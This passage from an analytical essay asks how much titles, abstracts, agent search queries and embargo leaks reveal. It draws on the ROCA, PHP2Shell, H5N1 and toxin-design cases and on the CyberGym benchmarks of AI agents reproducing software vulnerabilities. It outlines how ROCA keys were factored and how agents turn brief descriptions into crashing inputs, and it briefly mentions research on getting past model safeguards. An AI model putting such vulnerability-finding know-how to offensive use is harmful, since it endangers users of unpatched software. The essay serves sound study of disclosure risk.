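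Al Ameen treats 56 as an upper bound on the number of questions that the records cannot answer, since a better reader might answer some of them. Adding the sixth reader had already lowered the count from 61. But 56 could also be too low, because one lucky guess about one firm removes a question from the count. The study does not measure the leakage rate, which would require a person to judge, for each firm and question, whether the record supports an answer.

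Guessing can be an even larger problem with people than with firms. In a parallel test on sixteen invented people, the most common answers were right in 798 of 1,515 cases, or 52.7 per cent. This figure is only roughly comparable with the percentage for firms because the questions were different.

Poor reading causes the opposite error, because it makes a record look safer than it is. To measure this, Al Ameen planted 235 facts in news articles and added the articles to the firms' records, so the answers were certainly there. The language models recovered between 51 and 73 per cent of them. Al Ameen's program recovered 80 per cent after adjustments based on its earlier failures with the same articles. Al Ameen then made no further changes to the program and had another model reword the facts. This time the program found only 38 of the 233 facts that a checker had confirmed, or 16 per cent.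 A firm that used the program to check its own publications would have wrongly concluded that most of those facts were safe.

Al Ameen also used the planted facts to test a defence, replacing each of the 188 that the program had recovered with a true but less specific statement. For example, one article had named the board of directors as the body with final approval over major decisions, and the new version referred to the firm's "senior governance". A less specific statement fits more possibilities and so provides fewer bits. The program still found an answer for two facts after the rewording, so Al Ameen deleted those sentences.

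After these changes, the program recovered none of the 188 facts. The language models had previously recovered between 114 and 158 of them and now recovered none of those, though Llama produced one it had missed before. Rewording changed 40 per cent fewer characters than deleting every sentence would have. Adding neutral sentences while leaving the originals in place hid nothing from the program.

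This was an easy test, as Al Ameen acknowledges, because each fact appeared in only one place. Facts that appear in more than one record are harder to hide. In the experiment on invented people, Al Ameen placed each of 32 facts in two records. Deleting one copy of each left all 32 recoverable. Deleting both copies stopped the program from reading them, but the most common answer was still right for 22. Coarser wording can also fail if the surrounding text reveals the fact. In one of the firms' articles, an unchanged sentence near the reworded one let the language models approximate the hidden fact.

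If the authors of a private safety paper reword its title, they therefore need to check whether the old title, or something equivalent, survives in the grant record, a conference programme or a collaborator's CV. (How much such rewording would cost honest readers is a separate question.)

### What a search log reveals

Researchers also leave clues while they work. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies AI research agents that read a company's private documents and search the public web. An observer, perhaps with access to the search provider's systems, sees only the agent's web queries.

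In one example, an agent working for a retailer called Lee's Market searches for the company's online traffic growth in 2020 and then for its digital sales in the pandemic year. It then searches for the year when Instagram's content share was 15 per cent. The first two queries show what the agent wants to know but not the answer. The third contains a number but has no obvious connection to the retailer. An observer who sees all three can guess that the agent took the 15 per cent figure from a private document and that it is the growth in Lee's online traffic. This is close to the exclusive-or case, although the observer is making a reasonable guess, not a deduction.

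The benchmark has 1,001 chains of questions, in which the agent needs each answer to ask the next question. The answers come partly from the internal documents of three companies and partly from public web pages. A language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, played the observer and also judged its success. Gurung and colleagues measured three kinds of leakage:

- Intent leakage occurs when the observer can work out which questions the agent is researching.
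- Answer leakage occurs when the observer can answer a private question about the company's documents after being shown the question.
- Full-information leakage occurs when the observer can state a true private fact without any such prompt.

Answer leakage slightly overstates the danger, because the question directs the observer to connections it might otherwise have missed. Full-information leakage is the most serious type and intent leakage the weakest, but even intent leakage may be damaging enough in sensitive safety research, since it reveals where to look.

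Across six untrained models, the observer recovered at least some of the private information from between 9.7 and 42.9 per cent of the chains. This overall measure combines answer leakage and full-information leakage, and it counts partly correct statements. Lucky guesses probably inflate it less than they inflated scores in Al Ameen's experiment, because the private facts tended to be specific figures, such as 500 job applications, and the instructions for compiling them excluded easily guessed facts.

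Asking a model not to reveal private information in its searches had very uneven effects. The overall leakage rate fell from 9.7 to 1.9 per cent for Gemma 4 31B but stayed just under 40 per cent for StepFun-3.5-Flash. Gurung and colleagues therefore tried training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to search more discreetly. After each batch of queries, a second model estimated the probability that the queries so far had leaked something private. The training imposed a penalty based on two comparisons, one for the new batch alone and one for how much the batch added to what the recent queries had already revealed. The second comparison is similar to the chain rule, in which each term measures what a record adds to those before it.

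Suppose the estimated probability of a leak is 0.40 for the new batch alone, 0.55 for the earlier queries and 0.90 for all of them together. The first comparison gives no penalty, because it ignores probabilities below 0.5. The second gives a penalty of 0.35, the rise from 0.55 to 0.90. The training applies the larger penalty, so it discourages a batch that would have looked acceptable by itself.

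| Measure, as a percentage of question chains | Before training | Trained for the task only | Trained for the task and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions answered correctly | 48.7 | 59.3 | 58.1 |
| Intent leakage | 51.1 | 63.5 | 24.2 |
| Answer leakage | 18.7 | 28.5 | 3.5 |
| Full-information leakage | 11.7 | 17.1 | 0.6 |
| Overall leakage of private information | 34.0 | 51.8 | 6.5 |

Training for the task alone made the model better at research, but it also leaked more, partly because it issued more queries. With the privacy penalty, the model kept nearly all of the improvement and leaked far less, even though its web queries rose from 3.8 to 5.1 per chain. The share of queries that named the company fell from 42.9 to 16.8 per cent, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3 to 5.3 per cent. One would expect this to break a synergistic leak, because if the queries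 never mention Lee's Market, an observer has nothing to connect the 15 per cent to.

It is less clear how much of the leakage came from combining queries, because Gurung and colleagues did not test what the observer could infer from each query separately. Some of it certainly came from single queries. In an example that they describe as mosaic-style leakage, the last query nearly states the private fact by itself, since it names the company, MediConn, and mentions a 15 per cent reduction in consultation time after system enhancements.

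The closest thing to a comparison comes from training the model with only part of the penalty. Overall leakage was 15.1 per cent when the penalty covered only what each batch revealed alone, 14.5 per cent when it covered only what each batch added to earlier ones, and 6.5 per cent when it covered both. Checking batches one at a time seems to miss a good deal of leakage. But a batch can contain several queries, so even the first penalty covered some combinations. The figures also describe the effects of training rather than how much information the queries contained.

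The experiment also favoured the observer, who saw every query for one task in order, with no one else's searches mixed in. The chains of questions were designed to make private answers useful in later searches, and Gurung and colleagues accept that real users are unlikely to ask such questions directly. The same model compiled the private facts, labelled the training data and did most of the judging.

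As a check, they had a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, act as observer and judge for 100 of the chains. It found more leakage throughout, but the three conditions ranked in the same order: 52.0 per cent before training, 75.7 per cent after training for the task alone and 14.3 per cent after privacy training. Intent was much harder to hide, and even after privacy training Opus could identify at least one of the research questions in 75.7 per cent of the chains, compared with 96.3 per cent before.

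## Titles, abstracts and announcements

Computer security has some of the best evidence on how much a title, an abstract or a short announcement gives away. Researchers who find a flaw in widely used software usually agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw private so that the maker can fix it. They often announce that the flaw exists before they publish the details, because users need time to protect themselves. Other experts can then try to work out the details, and the full publication shows how close they came.

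### Rebuilding the ROCA attack

In January 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner organisations found a flaw in a software library that the chip maker Infineon supplied for smartcards and security tokens. They told Infineon in early February and agreed to wait eight months before making the flaw public. *Public disclosure*, which the university's cryptography centre, CRoCS, put online on 16 October, lists the affected products and explains what their owners should do.

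The flaw concerned RSA, a common system for encrypting messages and signing documents. Each user has two large secret primes and publishes their product. Anyone who can factor the product back into the two primes can read the user's messages and forge the user's signature. Factoring is impractical if the primes are large and random, but the primes from Infineon's library had a regular structure. CRoCS put the worst-case cost of breaking a key at $76 for 1,024 bits and about $40,000 for 2,048 bits.

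CRoCS also published the title of its forthcoming paper, "The Return of Coppersmith's Attack: Practical Factorization of Widely Used RSA Moduli". It released a free tool, with its source code, for checking whether a key came from the flawed library, but withheld the attack method until a conference two weeks later.

*Reconstructing ROCA* (2017) describes how two academic cryptographers, Bernstein and Lange, decided not to wait and worked out the attack from what CRoCS had released.

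They began with the tool's source code. The tool divides N by a series of small primes and examines the remainders. For Infineon's keys, dividing N by 11 always leaves 1 or 10, and dividing it by 37 always leaves 1, 10 or 26. With an ordinary key, the first division can leave any of 10 remainders and the second any of 36, so only one ordinary key in 60 would pass both checks.

Bernstein and Lange noticed that 1, 10 and 26 are the only remainders that powers of 10 leave when divided by 37. If the software had generated p and q so that each left one of these remainders, their product would too. This was the simplest explanation of the pattern, and it meant that an attacker would know something about the secret primes.

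Mathematicians had already published ways to use such knowledge. As a small example, 10,403 is the product of two primes. Someone who knows that the smaller one leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20 has to try only 21, 41, 61, 81 and 101, and finds that 101 works. The published algorithms are far more efficient than trying numbers in turn. The strongest, from 1998, calculates a prime factor p of N directly from the remainder when p is divided by a number about as large as the fourth root of N. Knowing that remainder amounts to knowing half of p's digits.

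Bernstein and Lange had these main ideas within a day. They then emailed the CRoCS researchers a more specific guess, that the software computed powers of a single number for all the small primes at once. The researchers confirmed it but gave no further details.

On 20 October, Bernstein and Lange returned to the problem. They downloaded many public email-encryption keys, kept those that passed the tool's checks, and looked for more patterns. When they divided these keys by the product of 2, 11, 37, 97 and 331, they found only six different remainders, although separate patterns for each prime would have allowed 72. All six were remainders of powers of 65,537, so the software used that number.

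An attacker could now list the possible remainders of p and run the 1998 algorithm on each. The full list would have been far too long, but the structure determined much more about p than the algorithm needed. Bernstein and Lange could therefore use a smaller divisor, which left fewer remainders to try. CRoCS's researchers confirmed that the resulting program broke real Infineon keys. After further improvements, it ran 5 to 25 per cent faster than the attack CRoCS had announced. All this took less than a week, and neither Bernstein nor Lange was working on it full time.

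| What Bernstein and Lange used | What they got from it |
|---|---|
| Source code of the key-checking tool | The pattern in the keys |
| Published algorithms | A way to get from the pattern to the primes |
| Public keys downloaded from the internet | The number that produced the pattern |
| Replies from CRoCS's researchers | Confirmation of their guesses, and a narrower range for the primes |
| The paper's title | Support for a guess based on the tool |

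The title therefore contributed little. Bernstein and Lange write only that it "sounded consistent" with what they had inferred. It might have mattered more without their other evidence. Coppersmith's method finds primes about which an attacker already has partial information, so a specialist could have inferred from the title that part of each prime was predictable. But the method also works against other flaws. Bernstein, Lange and others had used it in 2013 against Taiwanese identity cards, which had a faulty random number generator, and CRoCS had to explain that its own attack was different. Someone with only the title might have spent the two weeks looking for another faulty random number generator.

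A title reveals much more when the method is simple. In November 2025, researchers who had found a way past the safeguards of many AI models withheld their prompts but named the general approach in their paper's title.

The tool was the serious leak in the ROCA case, but CRoCS had a good reason to release it. CRoCS had already found about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought there might be up to a thousand times more, and owners needed a way to check theirs. CRoCS also offered online checkers, which keep their code on a server. Releasing only those would have slowed Bernstein and Lange down, but they could still have looked for a pattern in the keys that the checkers flagged. The leak was also redundant, because a paper by an overlapping group had reported in August 2016 that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random and that the primes had the same restriction. Bernstein and Lange had not read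 that paper, though an attacker might have.

Bernstein and Lange conclude that CRoCS had released "the critical information in the paper". This is true for readers like them, who had used Coppersmith's method on smartcard keys four years earlier. It is much less clear that an ordinary criminal could have used the tool's list of remainders. The time saved was also modest. Estonia, which had issued 750,000 identity cards with these keys, started blocking them on 3 November, the day after CRoCS presented its paper. An attacker who had matched Bernstein and Lange's pace would have had about eleven days to use the attack before the blocking began. They suspect that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier, but this is a guess.

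Bernstein and Lange also posted hash commitments on Twitter. These short fingerprints did not reveal their method but would later prove what they had known and when. But with the last one they announced that their attack was now faster than CRoCS's, so readers learned that outsiders could reconstruct the attack in days.

### A guess and a hint

Two older cases differ from ROCA in what readers had besides the announcement. In July 2008, several software makers released a coordinated fix for a flaw in the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Dan Kaminsky, who had found the flaw, asked other researchers not to speculate about it in public until a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. Thirteen days after the announcement, the researcher Thomas Dullien, better known as Halvar Flake, published a guess that was largely right. A security company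 that already knew the details then posted an account confirming the guess. It soon took the post down, but working attack code was public within days.

Dullien had the fix as well as the announcement. The fix made certain requests between computers harder to predict, so an expert could infer that the attack involved predicting them. The company's confirmation also mattered because it showed which guess was right, much as the government's lawsuit had done for Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb.

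In 2014, the abstract for a planned Black Hat talk helped the developers of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers. The speakers, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that an attacker could identify hundreds of thousands of users for less than 3,000 dollars, but did not explain how. Tor's developers learned from the abstract that an attack existed, that it was cheap and whom to ask about it.

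The abstract did not show the developers where to look. They say they spent months pressing the researchers for information before getting hints about the type of message the attack used. They then searched the network for such messages and found a group of computers that had been carrying out an attack since January. They removed the computers in early July, and the conference talk never took place. The authors' names may have been the most useful part of the abstract, since without them the developers would have had nobody to question.

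### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70 per cent of the websites whose server language is known. On 20 October 2026, a user of the Hacker News forum posted about two unfixed flaws in it, which soon became known as PHP2Shell. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the user gave the flaws' catalogue numbers, rated them at the maximum severity of 10, and claimed that an attacker could use them to take over a server running any version since PHP 5. The user later said that they had not known the news was under embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

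The post soon came down, but screenshots had spread. Someone also leaked a screenshot of an attack tool, and a short video of an attack appeared briefly. The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP's developers moved the release of the fixes from 22 October to 21 October.

Most of what leaked was metadata, which disclosed that the flaws existed, how severe they were and which versions they affected, but not a working method of attack. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, compared what people had inferred with the private advisories. People were right that the flaws were critical (PHP's own rating was 9.2) and that an attacker would not need to log in. They were wrong about most of the details that would have helped an administrator protect a server. The most widely repeated advice, to switch off a particular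 feature, helped with only one of the two flaws. None of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the temporary measure that PHP's developers recommended first for the other flaw.

That advice also leaked information, because an attacker can infer from a recommendation to switch off a feature that the flaw probably involves that feature. So the rumours narrowed the search for one of the flaws, but they may have misdirected attackers looking for the other.

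The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made a harmless inference from PHP's public pre-release builds, naming the four versions that would probably contain the fixes. The developers released those four versions the next day.

It is much harder to establish what attackers learned from the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) also dates the first attempts to 17 October. The forum post came three days later, so it cannot have caused those attempts. Someone may have found the flaws independently or heard about them privately.

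OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes attempted attacks on the security company's decoy servers. Over about two days, OffSeq recorded two types of attempt from nine internet addresses. The first attempt of one type came on the evening of the leak, sixteen hours before the fixes, and the first of the other type came two hours and twenty minutes after the fixes. Because the decoys record attacks but cannot be compromised, the records show that people were trying but not whether their attempts would have worked.

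Attackers could learn far more from the fixes than from the forum post, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that mass activity began shortly after the release, around the same time that public proofs of concept (programs showing that a weakness is real) emerged.

This is why the conduct of Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software, was controversial. Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the non-profit PHP Foundation accused the company of breaking the embargo. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks had justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports did not hold up. If attackers already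 had the method, an early fix protected Chainguard's customers with little harm to anyone else, but otherwise it gave attackers a head start against everyone who was still waiting.

The leak caused disruption even without mass attacks. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. The early warning also gave administrators a day to prepare. Nine days later, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* supports this assessment. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

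The history of the PHP flaws shows that disclosing the existence of an attack matters most when people already know about the flaw but have dismissed it. Greig reports that an outside audit found one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's developers disagreed about how to fix it, and the work repeatedly stalled, partly because nobody knew how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif found a way, with some help from AI. Anyone who had dismissed the flaw since 2024 would have learned from the forum post that they were wrong, which could be enough reason to look again, even without technical details.

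### Measuring the value of a description

In these cases nobody knows how the same experts would have done without the announcement. An AI system can attempt the same search with and without a hint, so researchers can make the comparison properly. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a test that allows this, using 1,507 real weaknesses in how programs handle memory that 188 software projects had already fixed. An AI agent has to produce an input that crashes the version of the program before the fix but not the version after it.

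The agent can receive four different amounts of information:

| Level | What the agent receives | What it resembles in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's code before the fix | Searching without a hint |
| 1 | The code and a short description of the weakness | A public report without a proof of concept |
| 2 | All of this and a crash trace, which lists the functions and lines of code involved | A complete private report to the developers |
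| 3 | All of this, the fix and the repaired code | A fix that many users have not yet installed |

In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 reproduced the intended weakness in 3.5 per cent of cases without a description (level 0) and did significantly better with one (level 1). In the first version of their paper, no model scored above 11.9 per cent at level 1, so the description multiplied GPT-4.1's success rate by at most about 3.4. In the latest version, the best score at level 1 is 17.9 per cent, from Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 reached 22.0 per cent on a smaller set of 300 tasks when it could reason at length before acting.

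Scores at level 1 have since risen sharply. *CyberGym*, a web page that collects results for Anthropic's models, lists 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, dates the Mythos Preview score of 83.1 per cent to April 2026 and mentions that several companies now claim more than 90 per cent. It argues that level 1 no longer separates the best systems, because some of the remaining failures come from faults in the test. A current agent that has the code and a good description of a memory error can usually find and demonstrate the error.

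In one example, GPT-4.1 worked as an agent from a description of an error, which included the name of the function containing it and the condition that triggered it (one part of an image file had to be shorter than five bytes). The agent searched the code for words from the description, found the function, found a sample file of the right type and altered it until the program crashed. An agent that knew only that an image-processing program had a memory error would have had no specific words to search for.

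The main reason not to apply the scores to titles is that CyberGym's descriptions contain more information than most titles. The descriptions are short, with a median of 24 words, but Wang and colleagues removed cases in which the developers' notes lacked information such as the approximate location and cause of the error. Few authors would put either in the title of a private paper. "Durability of Refusals in Biology Assistants", the title of the invented paper about a failed safeguard, is much closer to level 0 than to level 1.

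*AgentCyberRange* (2026) divides the information it gives agents attacking websites into finer steps. The agent first receives only the site's address, then is also told which pages are vulnerable, and finally the type of each vulnerability. Researchers could adapt this design to measure the effect of titles directly by giving one group of agents a paper's real title and another group a vaguer one.

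### Searching without a description

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large test that gives the agent no description of the weakness. It includes 920 weaknesses from 139 projects. The agent receives a program's code and the tools to build it, and must find a weakness, produce an input that triggers it and write a fix. In a separate condition, the agent receives a crashing input and a log of the crash, and only has to write the fix.

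| Model | Found an input that crashes the program | Found and fixed the intended weakness | Wrote a valid fix when given a crashing input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 22.2% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 20.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 15.7% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 26.2% | 85.8% |

Except in the last row, each attempt had a limit of ten dollars and ninety minutes.

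The 22.2 per cent here and the 83.1 per cent for Mythos on the original CyberGym come from different models, tasks and budgets, and only CyberGym-E2E requires a working fix. The two figures therefore don't show that a description makes success almost four times as likely.

The comparison within the table is better, because each row uses the same model and the same tasks. GPT-5.4 wrote a valid fix for 87.1 per cent of the weaknesses when it had a crashing input, but found and fixed only 22.2 per cent without one. Shi and colleagues conclude that finding the weakness is the main obstacle. But a crashing input fully demonstrates the weakness, so the gap of 65 percentage points is better understood as a generous upper limit on how much a hint might help. The unaided score may also be too low, because programs often contain several weaknesses and finding and fixing one other than the intended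 one did not count. Shi and colleagues suggest asking agents to find as many as possible, which would probably raise the score.

The first column matters more to someone who only wants to break into a program, because they do not care which weakness they find. GPT-5.4 found an input that crashed the program in about two thirds of cases, though turning a crash into a usable attack takes more work. A leaked description is most valuable to someone who needs one particular weakness, such as a rival trying to learn what a laboratory has discovered, or an attacker whose target has already fixed the easier ones.

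A larger budget can partly replace a hint. In an earlier round with 615 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 found and fixed some weakness in 11.0 per cent of cases for five dollars, 19.2 per cent for ten dollars and 34.1 per cent with no cost limit. One might expect hints to become worthless as searching gets cheaper, but this is true only in the end. In the earlier example, a rival has 4,096 candidate weaknesses, a paper's title cuts these to 256, and the company will release a fix in eight days. The rival's chance of finding the weakness in time depends on how many candidates it can test in a day:

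| Candidates tested per day | Chance without the title | Chance with the title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 10 | 2% | 31% |
| 100 | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The title hardly matters for the slowest rival, because eight days is too short with or without it. It makes the largest difference for a rival testing a hundred candidates a day, raising the chance of success from 20 per cent to certainty. A rival that can test a thousand a day doesn't need the title. These figures are invented, but they suggest that better AI agents may make titles more dangerous for some time before making them irrelevant. The stage will vary between subjects, because an agent can test thousands of program inputs in an hour, but nobody can test biological hypotheses that fast.

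### Predicting the missing result

If an abstract describes a study's question and method but omits the result, a reader can still try to predict it. Language models are good at an easier version of this task. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues showed models and neuroscientists two versions of the same abstract, one with altered results, and asked which was real. The models were right about 81 per cent of the time and the neuroscientists about 63 per cent. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they were using information from the background and methods.

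*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) describes a test closer to AI safety. Models read descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and predicted which had performed better in published experiments. A version of GPT-4.1 trained for this task, with access to earlier papers, was right 77 per cent of the time, while ordinary models did no better than chance. On a subset of pairs about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4 per cent and human experts scored 48.9 per cent.

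Both tests offered two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Someone reading the abstract of a private paper isn't given possible answers and must think of the result before judging whether it is likely. The scores also reflect what the models had already learned about the field, so some of the correct predictions may not have depended on the descriptions, as in Al Ameen's experiment.

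## Published findings with withheld methods in biology and chemistry

Biologists and chemists who fear misuse have occasionally published a result but withheld the method or the data. This partial publication deliberately tells readers that something is possible and who did it, but not how, whereas an abstract that omits the result leaves readers to guess it. For the invented project on refusals, the equivalent would be a paper titled "Failure of Refusals after Model Updates" that leaves out the situation in which refusals fail.

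### The H5N1 influenza dispute

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that is highly dangerous to people but does not spread easily among them. Nobody knew until 2011 whether it could adapt to spread between mammals through the air. That year two groups independently made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*.

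The main result was public before either paper appeared. Fouchier had described the work at a conference in September and to journalists covering it, according to a statement by the editor of *Science* in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The most widely read press reports followed in late November, according to the dates in Tiki-Toki's online timeline *H5N1*.

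On 30 November the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, asked *Science* to delete details of the methods and the specific mutations. On 20 December the board announced its advice that the journals could print both papers' general conclusions but not "the methodological and other details that could enable replication" by people who meant harm, as quoted in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) later explained that governments needed to know H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but that the details would let others make such a virus.

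Fouchier's group disagreed but still sent *Science* a revised version, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The redacted papers never appeared. In February 2012, the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting. The WHO then advised full publication, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Both groups revised their papers, and in late March the NSABB met again and voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some further clarifications.

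The majority had changed its mind mainly because the revised papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority therefore saw little near-term risk of misuse. New field data also suggested that people who monitor flu in animals and humans could use the list of mutations. And the majority feared that other countries would think the United States was withholding health information, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic.

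The six dissenters thought the modified viruses in Fouchier's revised paper appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain and could also spread. They doubted the benefits too, arguing that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so looking for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones, and that existing surveillance could not have caught a fast-spreading strain in time.

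Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* noted that *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both papers included methods and mutations that the board had first wanted the journals to delete. The board did ask Fouchier not to add anything that would enable someone to make a virus with both dangerous properties.

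### Whether the details still mattered

The journals printed the details, so nobody can know what deleting them would have prevented. The virologist Vincent Racaniello thought it would have prevented only good research. In National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?*, he accepted that publishing plans for a nuclear weapon might help a terrorist, but argued that Fouchier's finding enabled only more experiments. He added that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists with a fresh view. Such scientists would probably not be on a list of approved readers.

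Arguably, the deletions also came too late. The NSABB itself found that both groups had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories were likely considering similar experiments. Researchers at a capable laboratory who had read the newspapers knew that the approach worked, which had been the main uncertainty.

An invented example shows why this argument holds for some readers but not others. Suppose a laboratory is considering a 24-month project with a one in ten chance of working. On average, it would spend 240 months on such projects for each success. If a rival announces that this project works, the expected time falls to 24 months. If the rival also publishes its method, the time might fall to 3 months. The announcement saves 216 months, and the method saves only 21 more. But a group that lacks the skill for the 24-month version gains nothing from the announcement, while the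 method might enable it to do the project.

Deleting the details of a published result therefore protects mainly against people of middling skill, because the most capable can often manage without the details and the least capable cannot use them. The board raised roughly this concern in 2011, that the specific findings would let someone make the virus without first having to search for the mutations. Neither side had measured how many people were in that middle group.

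People who favoured full publication thought the mutations would help health officials but would not help an attacker much. These claims are in tension, but both can be true because an official only has to recognise a mutation in a sample, while an attacker has to build and handle a virus. All 18 voting members of the board supported creating a way to give sensitive details only to people who needed them. No such system existed, so in practice the board had to choose between releasing the details to everyone and withholding them from almost everyone.

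### The botulinum toxin papers

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on botulinum toxin without their most sensitive data. The toxin, which bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. A team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health had tested a sample from a sick baby and found what it believed was the first new type in more than 40 years. According to GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), the team called it type H and said the available treatments could not neutralise it.

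Researchers who discovered a new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could make it before an antitoxin existed, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. The journal waived its rule that authors must put such sequences in a public database. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use* that they knew of no earlier life-science paper that had omitted data for security reasons. The team had consulted several federal agencies, but Korch (2014) wrote in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* that there was no official recommendation to withhold the sequence.

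The public part of the papers thus described a deadly toxin with no antidote, which turned out to be wrong. In June 2015, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin reported that the standard licensed antitoxin completely blocked the toxin in mice and in cell cultures. They considered the toxin a variant of a known type. The study's first author, Susan Maslanka, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, which may have been weaker, but called this explanation a guess.

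Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had published the sequence in December 2014, six months before that study. No one had yet published evidence that an antitoxin worked, but the agency had consulted the CDC and knew of its early results. An alert outsider might have inferred from the release that the danger had been overstated, since a federal agency is unlikely to publish the sequence of a toxin it believes to be untreatable.

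Paul Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, wrote a commentary praising the journal for publishing the warning without the dangerous data. He noted that vetted laboratories had received the bacterial strain under federal rules and could check the claim, but he thought they should have received it sooner, perhaps before the papers appeared. He also objected to withholding the sequence from everyone. Confidential sharing would have helped researchers working on countermeasures, and other scientists later had to determine the sequence again. Keim suggested giving such data to a neutral third party or setting a date for its release.

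The tests that corrected the original claim used the toxin itself, so withholding the sequence did not prevent them. Still, the case shows that partial publication can spread a frightening conclusion immediately while the people who could show it is mistaken must wait for access. Participants in the H5N1 debate had largely overlooked this problem.

### A computer that designed toxic molecules

Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses AI to look for new medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the company to speak about how such technology might be misused. The company's software normally avoids toxic molecules, but for the talk the researchers had it search for them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including known chemical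 weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues published a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 with a two-sentence abstract. The first sentence says that a security conference explored how AI for drug discovery could be misused to design biochemical weapons, and the second says that "a thought experiment evolved into a computational proof". The abstract discloses that someone had tried the idea on a computer and that it worked, but it doesn't give the number of molecules, the time taken or the method.

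The article gives the numbers and outlines the approach, but states that the authors withheld the details from publication and let the journal's reviewers see them. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that Spiez Laboratory approved the manuscript before submission. The editor and reviewers then cut further details that the authors had thought safe. Several people with different knowledge therefore checked the text, and they disagreed about which details were safe to publish.

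The authors justified publishing as a way to warn their own field. They had never considered that their work might be misused, and they assumed that other drug designers hadn't either. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call". Urbina and Ekins also limited the research itself, deciding not to narrow down the list of molecules or test any of them, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe agreed, saying that once they could show the threat was real, they were obliged not to go further.

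Critics doubted that the researchers had shown a threat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, told the magazine that what seems possible in theory has often proved impossible in practice, and that restricting the software could be premature. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an unreasonable spectre, given how many such weapons already exist. If these critics are right, withholding the details protected very little, because the main obstacle comes after the computational work.

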